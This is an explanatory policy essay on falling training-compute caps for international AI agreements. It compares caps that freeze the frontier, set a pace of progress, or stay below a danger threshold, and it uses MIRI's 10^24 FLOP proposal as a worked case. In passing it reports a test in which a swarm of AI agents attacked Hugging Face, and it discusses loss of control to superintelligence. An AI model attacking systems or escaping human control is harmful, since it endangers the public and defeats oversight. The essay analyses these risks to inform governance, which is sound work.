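# What level of AI capability should a falling limit on training compute hold in place?

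## Why a limit on training compute would have to fall, and what it could be for

A falling compute cap is a proposed rule for international agreements on artificial intelligence. It would forbid training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, and it would lower that amount over the years because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less. Its supporters mostly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They broadly agree that the cap must be able to fall, but they have written much less about what lowering it is supposed to hold in place, even though the cap's level in any given year depends on that.

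### Counting operations

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 such chips for a week at full speed, and more in practice, since real runs fall well short of full speed.

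People disagree about which stages of training should count toward the total. Developers first train a model at length on a huge dataset (pre-training), then refine its behavior in shorter stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the later stages had usually taken about 1% as much compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts the later stages too. For a cap, counting every stage seems clearly better, because developers would have an incentive to move work into any stage the rule ignored.

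### Why limit compute and not capability

Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but that no one can confidently predict this before training. A developer can, however, estimate the training compute in advance from the design of the model and the quantity of data, and has to do so anyway because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the code or the data.

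If governments let developers train any model and tested it afterward, instead of limiting training compute, a ban on the models that failed could come too late, as Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window*. A trained model is a file, about a terabyte in size for the leading downloadable models, and a government that deleted a dangerous one could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Use is also much harder to police than training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to watch small sites everywhere instead of a small number of enormous ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that tests also don't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

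A limit on training compute matters because a model's capability depends a good deal on compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its errors on data. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them or when they pursue the wrong goals.

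Each link in that chain is only approximate, though. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Harm also depends on who has the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, and they recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast.

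Errors in the proxy matter more under a cap than under a filter. If a harmless model is over a filter's threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, but if it is over a cap, nobody may build it. A dangerous model below the cap gets no second check unless the agreement adds one.

A training limit alone also leaves a gap, because many current models do better when they spend longer on a problem or try it many times, and that computation happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering. Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous results need a lot of computation at the time of use, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

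### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach each level of capability. This reduction is called algorithmic progress, though it includes the effect of better data, and Ho (2026), in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, suggests that most of the gain might come from better data.

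*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the size of the shift precisely. If training with a new method A′ on C/f(C) operations matches the performance of an old method A on C operations, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of A′ over A at that scale. A gain of 5 means that the new method needs a fifth of the compute. The gain is written as a function of C because it may differ between small and large training runs.

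If the gain is the same at every scale, a single number can describe the pace of progress. The efficiency growth factor, G, is how many times smaller the compute needed for a given capability becomes each year. With G = 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10^24 in a year and 10^24 in two. Estimates of G range from 3 to 60 in the studies that Barnett cites.

The same shift also means more capability from the same compute, and effective compute expresses it that way round. It is the training compute of a run multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to some reference date. A run of F operations, t years after that date, has an effective compute of

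F × G^t

so a run with twice the effective compute is one that would have needed twice as many operations with the old methods. This is a simplification, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists what it leaves out. Progress may be faster at large scales than at small ones. It may also do more to cheapen capabilities that some model already has than to bring new ones within reach, and one number can't show the difference. The model uses effective compute all the same, noting that major AI companies plan with it.

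How large G looks also depends on which training compute a developer counts. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capability for 3% of its training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain if you count only the small model's training. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the large model's training compute be added to the small model's total, which eliminates the saving. An agreement that counts only the small model's training has to lower its cap faster to get the same effect.

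A cap written in operations has to fall because methods improve, not because hardware gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. This lets more people afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and so gives inspectors more runs to watch, but it doesn't change the capability that 10^24 FLOP can produce.

### What happens under a fixed cap

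If the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP and G is 3, the largest permitted run after one year will achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have when the agreement began, because methods will have improved. The equivalent is 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 2.7 × 10^25 after three. By then, developers can legally train a model that would have taken 27 times the limit at the start.

To cancel the gain, the cap has to shrink as fast as the methods improve. If F(0) is the cap at the start, then after t years it must be

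F(t) = F(0) / G^t

which in this case gives about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. It can be easier to think in halving times, the time in which the compute needed for a given capability drops by half. In months, that is 12 × log 2 / log G.

| G (per year) | Halving time | What a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years, in today's FLOP | Cap after three years that would cancel the gain |
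|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

Small disagreements about G lead to large disagreements about the cap, because the factor compounds. After three years, the caps for G = 3 and G = 60 differ by a factor of 8,000.

The cap by itself probably would not slow algorithmic progress enough to make lowering it unnecessary. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past innovations and the compute used to develop each, and estimates what fraction researchers could still have produced under caps of various sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. However, the compute used to develop innovations has been growing. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation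 among those that use a non-negligible amount will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and a cap at that level might then constrain progress.

Scher and colleagues would go further and ban much of the research that produces better methods. A perfect ban would bring G down to 1, and the cap could stay where it was. But some research would presumably continue in secret or under another name, and methods would also improve after the agreement was drafted but before it took effect. A ban is therefore a reason to expect the cap to fall more slowly, but it would be rash to assume the cap could stay fixed.

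Heim and Koessler also see reasons for raising a threshold. Regulators might learn that models just above it are harmless, or find that it now covers many small companies that can't afford to comply. The first reason applies whether the threshold triggers paperwork or is supposed to prevent a catastrophe, but the second has more force when it triggers paperwork.

### Where the idea came from

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *TIME* that the moratorium on large training runs should be worldwide and indefinite, with a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to lower that limit over the coming years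 to make up for more efficient training algorithms. The article gives no starting figure for the limit and no rate at which it should fall.

That October, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a global compute cap as one of three policies to address the risk of extinction from AI. Aguirre's essay of March 2025 proposed that an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee such a limit, after negotiations among the countries that host advanced chip manufacturing. The agency could lower the limit if necessary to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe, which for Aguirre means something like provable guarantees. The compute needed for a given performance in image recognition had fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year, and Aguirre warns that if the same held for the most capable AI systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful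 one for very long".

Yudkowsky and Aguirre both speak of compensating for better algorithms, which suggests holding effective compute where it was when the agreement began. Barnett instead says the threshold must come down if developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model beneath it. A cap that started far below the compute needed to train such a model could stay fixed for years and still satisfy this condition, while the largest permitted model steadily improved.

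### Three things a cap could hold in place

A cap could hold frontier capability constant, so that nobody may train a model better than the best one when the agreement begins. It could instead keep every permitted model below a danger threshold, the capability above which a model would be unacceptably dangerous. That threshold could be above or below the capability of today's best model. Or the cap could hold risk constant, by keeping the probability that a permitted training run crosses the danger threshold at an accepted level, such as 5%.

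These goals lead to different caps even among people who agree on G. Suppose that G is 3, that the best model today took 10^26 FLOP, and that the best guess for the danger threshold is 10^27 FLOP with today's methods (all three numbers are made up). After one year, a cap that holds frontier capability constant is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap set at the danger threshold, with no margin for safety, is ten times higher, at 3.3 × 10^26. A cap that holds risk constant also depends on how uncertain the best guess is. If there is a 5% chance that the danger begins at 10^25 FLOP or less with today's methods, and 5% is the accepted risk, the cap is 3.3 × 10^24, a hundred times lower than the cap based on the best guess alone.

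## The case for holding frontier capability constant

If governments agree that nobody may train a model better than the best one in existence, they need to know how good that model is, how little compute would be enough to train its equal, and how fast that amount is falling. They don't need to know how capable a model must be to be dangerous, which is an advantage because nobody knows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a November 2025 post about the numbers in its draft treaty, acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system.

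At the frontier, by contrast, negotiators can test whatever measure they choose on an existing model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Deciding whether to hold that score or some other measure fixed is still hard.

A freeze at the current frontier would also give researchers models worth studying. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little about those risks from them. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He wants to slow progress rather than stop it, but his argument applies to a freeze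 as well.

Other harms have no capability threshold. MIRI distinguishes using a low cap to prevent superintelligence from using it to prevent any advance past the current frontier. Its example of someone with the second aim is a person worried about job loss, for whom even a marginal improvement could have a big effect. If each improvement lets employers hand a few more tasks to AI, the only way to avoid further harm is to hold capability at its present level.

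MIRI has the first aim. It hopes that the danger threshold is above the best existing model but isn't sure how far above, so it recommends staying below today's frontier as a precaution. Its proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is initially stricter than a freeze would be. If researchers later learned that the danger was still far off, MIRI could let the cap rise, but someone worried about jobs would have no reason to.

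### The formula

Let F\* be the least compute with which anyone could match the reference model on the day the agreement starts, using the best methods available that day. After t years, F\* / G^t is enough. A larger run, done well, would produce a better model. So the cap has to be

F(t) = F\* × G^(-t)

This is the earlier formula for canceling algorithmic progress, except that the starting cap is no longer a free choice. G is the rate of catch-up progress, meaning the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing model's capability.

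With F\* = 10^26, the cap falls like this:

| Years after the start | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^19 |

The falling cap reaches MIRI's 10^24 after about four years if G is 3, two years if G is 10, and eighteen months if G is 20. A fixed cap of 10^24 would keep new models at or below today's frontier for the same length of time, and would then have to start falling too.

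G could also be far outside this table. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research at one company. If methods alone produced that gain, a cap that started at 10^26 would need to be 10^20 a year later. The guess assumes that people go as fast as they can, which an agreement would presumably try to prevent.

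### Why F\* is not the compute that the reference model used

Starting the cap at the amount of compute used to train the reference model would permit a better model from the first day, because that amount is almost always higher than F\*, although it is easier to look up.

A model's capability can be matched with less training compute than its developer used, partly because methods have improved since then and partly because developers deliberately use more compute than the capability requires. For any compute budget, some combination of model size and quantity of data gives the lowest loss, but companies often choose a smaller model and more data because a small model costs less to run. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that models have been shrinking relative to the compute-optimal size by a factor of about 0.58 a year.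 A developer who cared only about capability could use the same compute to train a larger model on less data and get a more capable model.

Unlike an error in G, this mistake at least doesn't compound. If the reference model used k times F\*, the cap is k times too high every year, and the best permitted model stays log k / log G years of algorithmic progress ahead of the reference. That lead is one year when k and G are both 3.

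It is hard to establish a lower bound on F\*. If someone matches the reference model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then F\* is at most 5 × 10^25, but a company with better unpublished methods might need only half of that. A cap based on public evidence will therefore tend to be too high, so a negotiator who wants a freeze should start somewhat below the lowest figure anyone has demonstrated.

F\* also depends on how much compute the model may use when answering. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of ten by using about 25 times more compute when the model answers. This estimate is rough, because the token counts in the post's own example, 1.6 million and 111,300 for the same score on a science benchmark, differ by a factor of only 14. The substitution also has limits, since scores level off after a certain number of tokens. Still, an agreement that doesn't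 specify how much compute the model may use when answering leaves F\* uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten.

### How much compute the frontier takes now

Developers often keep secret how much compute they use for training, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative notes in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. Newer models have overtaken Grok 4.

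Some newer models took much less compute to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less. A cap at Grok 4's compute would have been at least five times what these models used. In the same report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, which is a strong argument against a fixed cap.

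"Most" means that the very best models may have used more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figures include the later stages of training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26. Nesov thinks methods that arrived later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, so that a developer could now reach the same level with 10^26. If so, the reference model's compute is three times F\*. Fable 5.2 would take more than three times F\*.

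10^26 FLOP is therefore a reasonable estimate of F\* for the best public model at the end of 2026. It is based on one company's partial disclosure and one commentator's guesses, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

### Which frontier, and on what date

Companies have better models than the ones they sell. 机器之心 reports that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which runs a little higher than Epoch AI's, and that the best of three unreleased models scores 186.3. The public Claude models gained 9.5 points between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2, so at that pace the 6.9-point gap puts the unreleased model several months ahead.

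If the agreement caps capability at the level of the best unreleased model, any company could still train and sell models more capable than those the public has used, and people worried about jobs would see another round of losses. Capping it at the level of the best public model sets a lower limit, but at least one company already uses a better model internally, and a rule about new training runs wouldn't take that model away.

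Including unreleased models also gives up some of the advantage of an observable frontier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens by acknowledging that the world can't see what happens inside those labs. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has committed to this. An agreement that counted unreleased models would need similar access at every company in every country that signed.

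The date on which the frontier is measured matters even more. MIRI expects its agreement to take effect one or two years after the post. Suppose it takes effect two years after signing, G is 3, and F\* is 10^26 at signing. If the reference is the frontier at signing, the cap on the first day of enforcement is 1.1 × 10^25. If the reference is the frontier on that first day, the cap depends on what companies do in between. If they keep the compute of their best runs at 10^26 and improve only their methods, it will be about 10^26, nine times the cap based on the frontier at signing. If they also increase the compute fivefold each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020, it will be 2.5 × 10^27, or 225 times that cap.

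Taking the later date would also reward developers for rushing to finish the biggest possible training run before the deadline. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 proposal discussed below, sets its baseline at January 1, 2022, a date already past, because if the baseline were the day of negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks. A past baseline would also work for a freeze, but models trained after that date would remain in use while nobody else could train their equals, and countries whose companies were behind would probably object.

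Whatever the date, the rule has to cover further training of existing models. MIRI's draft would let people keep using old models above the cap and refine them with up to 10^23 FLOP. That allowance may be tolerable if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but under a freeze any real gain in the best model is a violation. The simplest fix is to count the original model's training compute along with the refinement's. A model already at or above the falling cap could then receive no more training.

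### Letting capability rise at a chosen pace

Some people want the frontier to advance, only more slowly. The formula needs one more number for this. If effective compute may grow by a factor of R each year, the cap is

F(t) = F\* × (R / G)^t

Each year the cap is divided by G/R, where G is the factor by which algorithms improve that year and R is the factor by which capability is allowed to rise. Setting R to 1 holds capability constant. If R equals G, the cap stays where it is, and if R is larger than G, the cap goes up.

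*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes letting effective compute rise by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050, a figure from the researcher Jaime Sevilla. This means R = 1.58, so effective compute doubles every eighteen months and grows a hundredfold each decade. Starting from F\* = 10^26, the cap after three years would be 1.5 × 10^25 at G = 3, 4 × 10^23 at G = 10 and 5 × 10^22 at G = 20. Each of these caps is four times what it would be under a freeze, but still a steep fall from 10^26.

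The proposal defines a "training footprint" rather than using the term effective compute. The operations used for a base model count toward the footprint of anything built on it, and a major innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of r multiplies the footprint by r. The limit starts at 10^24 in 2022 and reaches 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026. The post puts GPT-4 at 2.8 × 10^25, which the limit would not have allowed until March 2029.

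The target is stricter than the post suggests. The post compares the target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year with the growth of training runs at the time, which was 0.5, and calls the existing trend 2.5 times too fast. But the 0.5 counts only operations, and the limit applies to operations and methods together. With G = 3, methods add nearly another 0.5, so the trend was about five times too fast. The same adjustment turns the 2026 limit of 6.3 × 10^24 in 2022 terms into about 8 × 10^22 actual operations, more than a thousand times below the estimate of F\* above.

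By 2026, the idea of choosing a pace had support inside frontier AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter signed by 1,171 of their employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers include Amodei, Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter requests the means to slow development, but doesn't specify a rate or call for a slowdown now.

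Pachocki later suggested tying the pace to safety research rather than the calendar. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each lab would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. A compute cap based on this proposal would freeze capability at each limit by falling at the full rate G until developers reached the milestone. It would then jump by whatever increase the next limit allowed and start falling again.

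The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published more detailed plans for the United States that August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. They set out four options:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, internal ones included. Companies might, for example, have to spend all their compute on running models for customers.
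- Minimum shares of compute for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety work whose code and results companies must publish (perhaps 25%). The government would measure capabilities, for instance with the ECI, and adjust the shares.
- A limit on the capability of models that companies may use to automate AI research. The best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
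- A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would judge.

They regard the pause as a stopgap until measures that let training resume are in place, and would use only one of the middle two. Both of those slow the research that gets more capability from each operation, without limiting the size of a training run. In the formula, this lowers G, whereas a falling cap takes G as given and offsets it.

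Slowing research may matter more than delaying individual runs. Anthropic announced in November that it would put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model behind the estimate is somewhat too pessimistic. A rule that new models must wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build their successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A falling cap, unlike a delay, also limits the size of every later run.

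### Is the present frontier a good place to stop?

A freeze would fix capability at whatever level the industry had reached when negotiations ended, and there is no particular reason to expect that level to be the right one. The frontier also advances quickly. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a record ECI score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by November 2026 the record was 174, held by Fable 5.2.

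A defender can answer that an agreement needs a limit people can accept without first agreeing about the future of AI. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* deliberately gives no justification for its number, so that people with different reasons can support it, and compares this to the 2°C limit in climate policy. The existing frontier has a similar appeal. This seems right about how to reach a deal, but it doesn't show that the existing level of capability is safe.

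The current frontier may not be safe to hold in place. MIRI thought in November 2025 that frontier models might already be close to some dangerous capabilities. Companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If an agreement took two years to enter into force and then froze the frontier at its new level, it could lock in models well past this point.

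The obvious reply is to freeze an older level, such as that of the best model a year before signing. The formula works just as well with a smaller F\*. But to decide how far back to go, negotiators have to judge which models are safe, and the freeze was attractive because it spared them that judgment. Another reply is that the dangerous models already exist, and a cap at least prevents worse ones. That is true, but the risk can still grow if more and more people can reach the same capability.

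The opposite complaint is that a freeze gives up benefits that could have been gained safely. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and writes that a threshold set too low would forgo a huge amount of value. The think tank IFP lists faster economic growth and new cures among the possible losses, and would slow specific research activities only once they cross a threshold for severe risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits, the danger that authoritarian states build AI first, and his belief that safe development is possible.

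The point about rivals applies mainly to one country stopping alone. An international cap that inspectors can verify would bind the rivals too, and Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating such a cap. On the benefits, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* argues that existing models would keep spreading through the economy for years after progress slowed, making goods cheaper and better. MIRI's draft also invites exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

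These replies reduce the loss but don't eliminate it, because some diseases will presumably need a better model than any that exists. How much the remaining loss should count depends on why someone wants the freeze. Someone who fears every further improvement in AI will accept it to avoid the harm. For someone who fears only superintelligence, the freeze gives up all the safe progress between today's frontier and the danger threshold, which is justified only while nobody can say how large that gap is.

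## The case for staying below a danger threshold

If the purpose of a cap is to prevent a catastrophe, it should keep models below the level of capability at which they could cause one, regardless of how capable today's best models are. Governments would let developers train models more capable than any that exist, as long as these stayed safely below the danger threshold. They would forbid training a model above the threshold even if some company already had one.

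Allowing AI to advance past today's frontier has some value for safety as well as prosperity. Scott Alexander's post *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists dangers that better AI might help with, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The longer the world waits for AI to become safe, the more likely it is that one of these disasters happens first. Alexander thinks that, on this consideration alone, the world could wait decades but not centuries.

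Staying below a danger threshold can call for a cap well above or well below a freeze at today's level, depending on how much compute it takes to reach the threshold. Someone who thinks present models are already too dangerous will want a cap below today's frontier immediately.

### Which danger

Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent superintelligence. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of weaker AI, terrible as that might be, whereas losing control to AI would be permanent. But the agreement they propose is meant to stop progress earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because such AI might produce something far smarter than people within months or a few years.

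Even someone who fears only superintelligence should probably treat automated AI research as the threshold. MIRI notes that if many people had an AI that could do AI research, inspectors would find it harder to enforce a ban on that research. Methods would then improve faster, and a compute cap that had been low enough would become too high.

The ability to help with weapons is a third candidate threshold, and probably the lowest. Companies already could not rule out this ability in 2025, so the threshold may be at or below the current frontier.

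AI may cross the thresholds in quick succession. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives separate forecasts for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence. In a July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. In his group's latest scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene.

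The thresholds could be very far apart in compute. As mentioned earlier, Redwood Research guessed that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation. The thresholds might be close in time only because automated researchers would cross a huge gap in effective compute very quickly. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that with today's methods serious help with weapons takes 10^26 FLOP, automated AI research 10^27 and superintelligence 10^30. Two negotiators who both want to "stay below the danger threshold" could then propose caps that differ by a factor of 10,000.

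### The formula

Let F_D be the training compute needed to reach the danger threshold with the methods of the day the agreement starts. Better methods reduce this amount by a factor of G each year, so after t years a developer needs only F_D / G^t. Permitting exactly that much would put the largest legal run right at the threshold, so the cap has to be lower by a safety margin, m:

F(t) = (F_D / m) × G^(-t)

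The margin is needed because the estimate of F_D may be too high, inspectors may miss some of a run's operations, and people may get more out of a finished model than its developer expected, for example by letting it compute for longer. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that this last possibility doesn't completely break MIRI's thresholds. But if letting a model compute for longer could replace nine-tenths of the training compute, that alone would use up a tenfold margin.

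The cap that holds frontier capability constant is F\* × G^(-t), where F\* is the least compute that can match today's best model. This cap and the danger-threshold cap both fall by a factor of G each year, so the danger-threshold cap is always F_D / (m × F\*) times the constant-capability cap. If F\* = 10^26 and F_D = 10^27, the two caps are identical with a margin of m = 10. The danger-threshold cap is ten times higher with no margin (m = 1) and ten times lower with a margin of 100.

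People who disagree about the goal therefore disagree about a single starting number, and they need the same information about G. But F\* refers to a capability that already exists, while F_D refers to one that may not. Better methods may reduce the compute needed for old capabilities faster than they reduce it for new ones, in which case G is smaller for F_D and the danger-threshold cap can fall more slowly.

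### What a low fixed cap buys

A cap that starts far enough below F_D doesn't have to fall right away. If it stays fixed at F(0), the largest permitted run reaches the threshold after

log(F_D / F(0)) / log(G)

years. For a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, that gives:

| F_D with the methods of the starting date | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| 10^26 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
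| 10^27 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |
| 10^29 | 10.5 years | 5 years | 3.8 years |

These are the times until the margin is gone. To keep a margin of 10 throughout, negotiators should use the times for a threshold ten times lower. With F_D = 10^27, the cap then has to start falling after 4.2, 2 or 1.5 years.

A fixed cap is much easier to negotiate and explain than one that shrinks every year, and the waiting period gives officials time to measure G. But the rule would look the same throughout, so nobody would notice the period ending. If F_D is 10^27 and G is 10, a cap of 10^24 starts with a margin of 1,000, which falls to 100 after a year and 10 after two.

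The period also begins when someone estimates F_D, which may be long before the agreement takes effect. A two-year delay would reduce that initial margin of 1,000 to about 110 at G = 3, 10 at G = 10 and 2.5 at G = 20.

### How MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must declare a run and get approval in advance, and inspectors can monitor and pause it. The treaty does not control smaller runs.

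MIRI doesn't think anyone can estimate F_D, so it didn't base these numbers on an estimate. Companies use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss from small experiments, but someone still has to work out what that loss implies for the abilities that matter. Benchmarks are one way to do this, but it is notoriously difficult to build one that matches real work. The predictions also hold only if methods and data stay the same, and both are improving rapidly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if an agreement stopped that improvement, so F_D could be easier to estimate after the agreement than before it.

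MIRI has no estimate of where the danger threshold lies, so it argues from caution. It compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute of two models that were near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A training run at the limit cost around a million dollars.

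The gap below the frontier is also a buffer for the one or two years that MIRI expected to pass before the agreement took effect. MIRI cites a finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 a year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster decline. More than a year has passed since MIRI's post without an agreement, so some of the buffer is gone.

MIRI calls the result a gamble. The world would be betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. Inspectors would probably allow monitored runs to use only methods from before that date. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the world would also be betting that illegal research doesn't make it possible to train a superintelligence with that little compute.

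The fog analogy is a good argument for braking, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 10^24 FLOP and not 10^23. Practical concerns favor a higher limit. MIRI points out that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000. Its draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22.

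A cautious limit could also block more harmless models as time passes. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), Epoch AI projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Each would use at least a hundred times the training compute MIRI would allow. If the danger threshold turned out to be 10^29 FLOP, nearly all of them could have been harmless. MIRI says it isn't attached to its numbers, and the draft lets officials change them.

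### A threshold nobody can locate

One objection is that the formula gives no cap if F_D is unknown, and the uncertainty is enormous. An older framework from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy starts from the compute needed to train AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work) and describes the exact figure as highly uncertain. The best-guess setting in the accompanying online model was 10^36 FLOP. One forecaster who used the model replaced this with 3 × 10^29, about three million times lower. At G = 10, that difference equals six and a half years of algorithmic progress.

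A defender can reply that a cap needs only a lower bound on the danger threshold, F_D. If thousands of people have used a model for a year, with good tools and strong incentives to get the most out of it, and nothing catastrophic has happened, then the threshold is probably above that model. A cap that keeps new models at or below that model's level is then probably safe. MIRI reasons in roughly this way, since it sets the limit below models that it believes aren't dangerous in the relevant sense.

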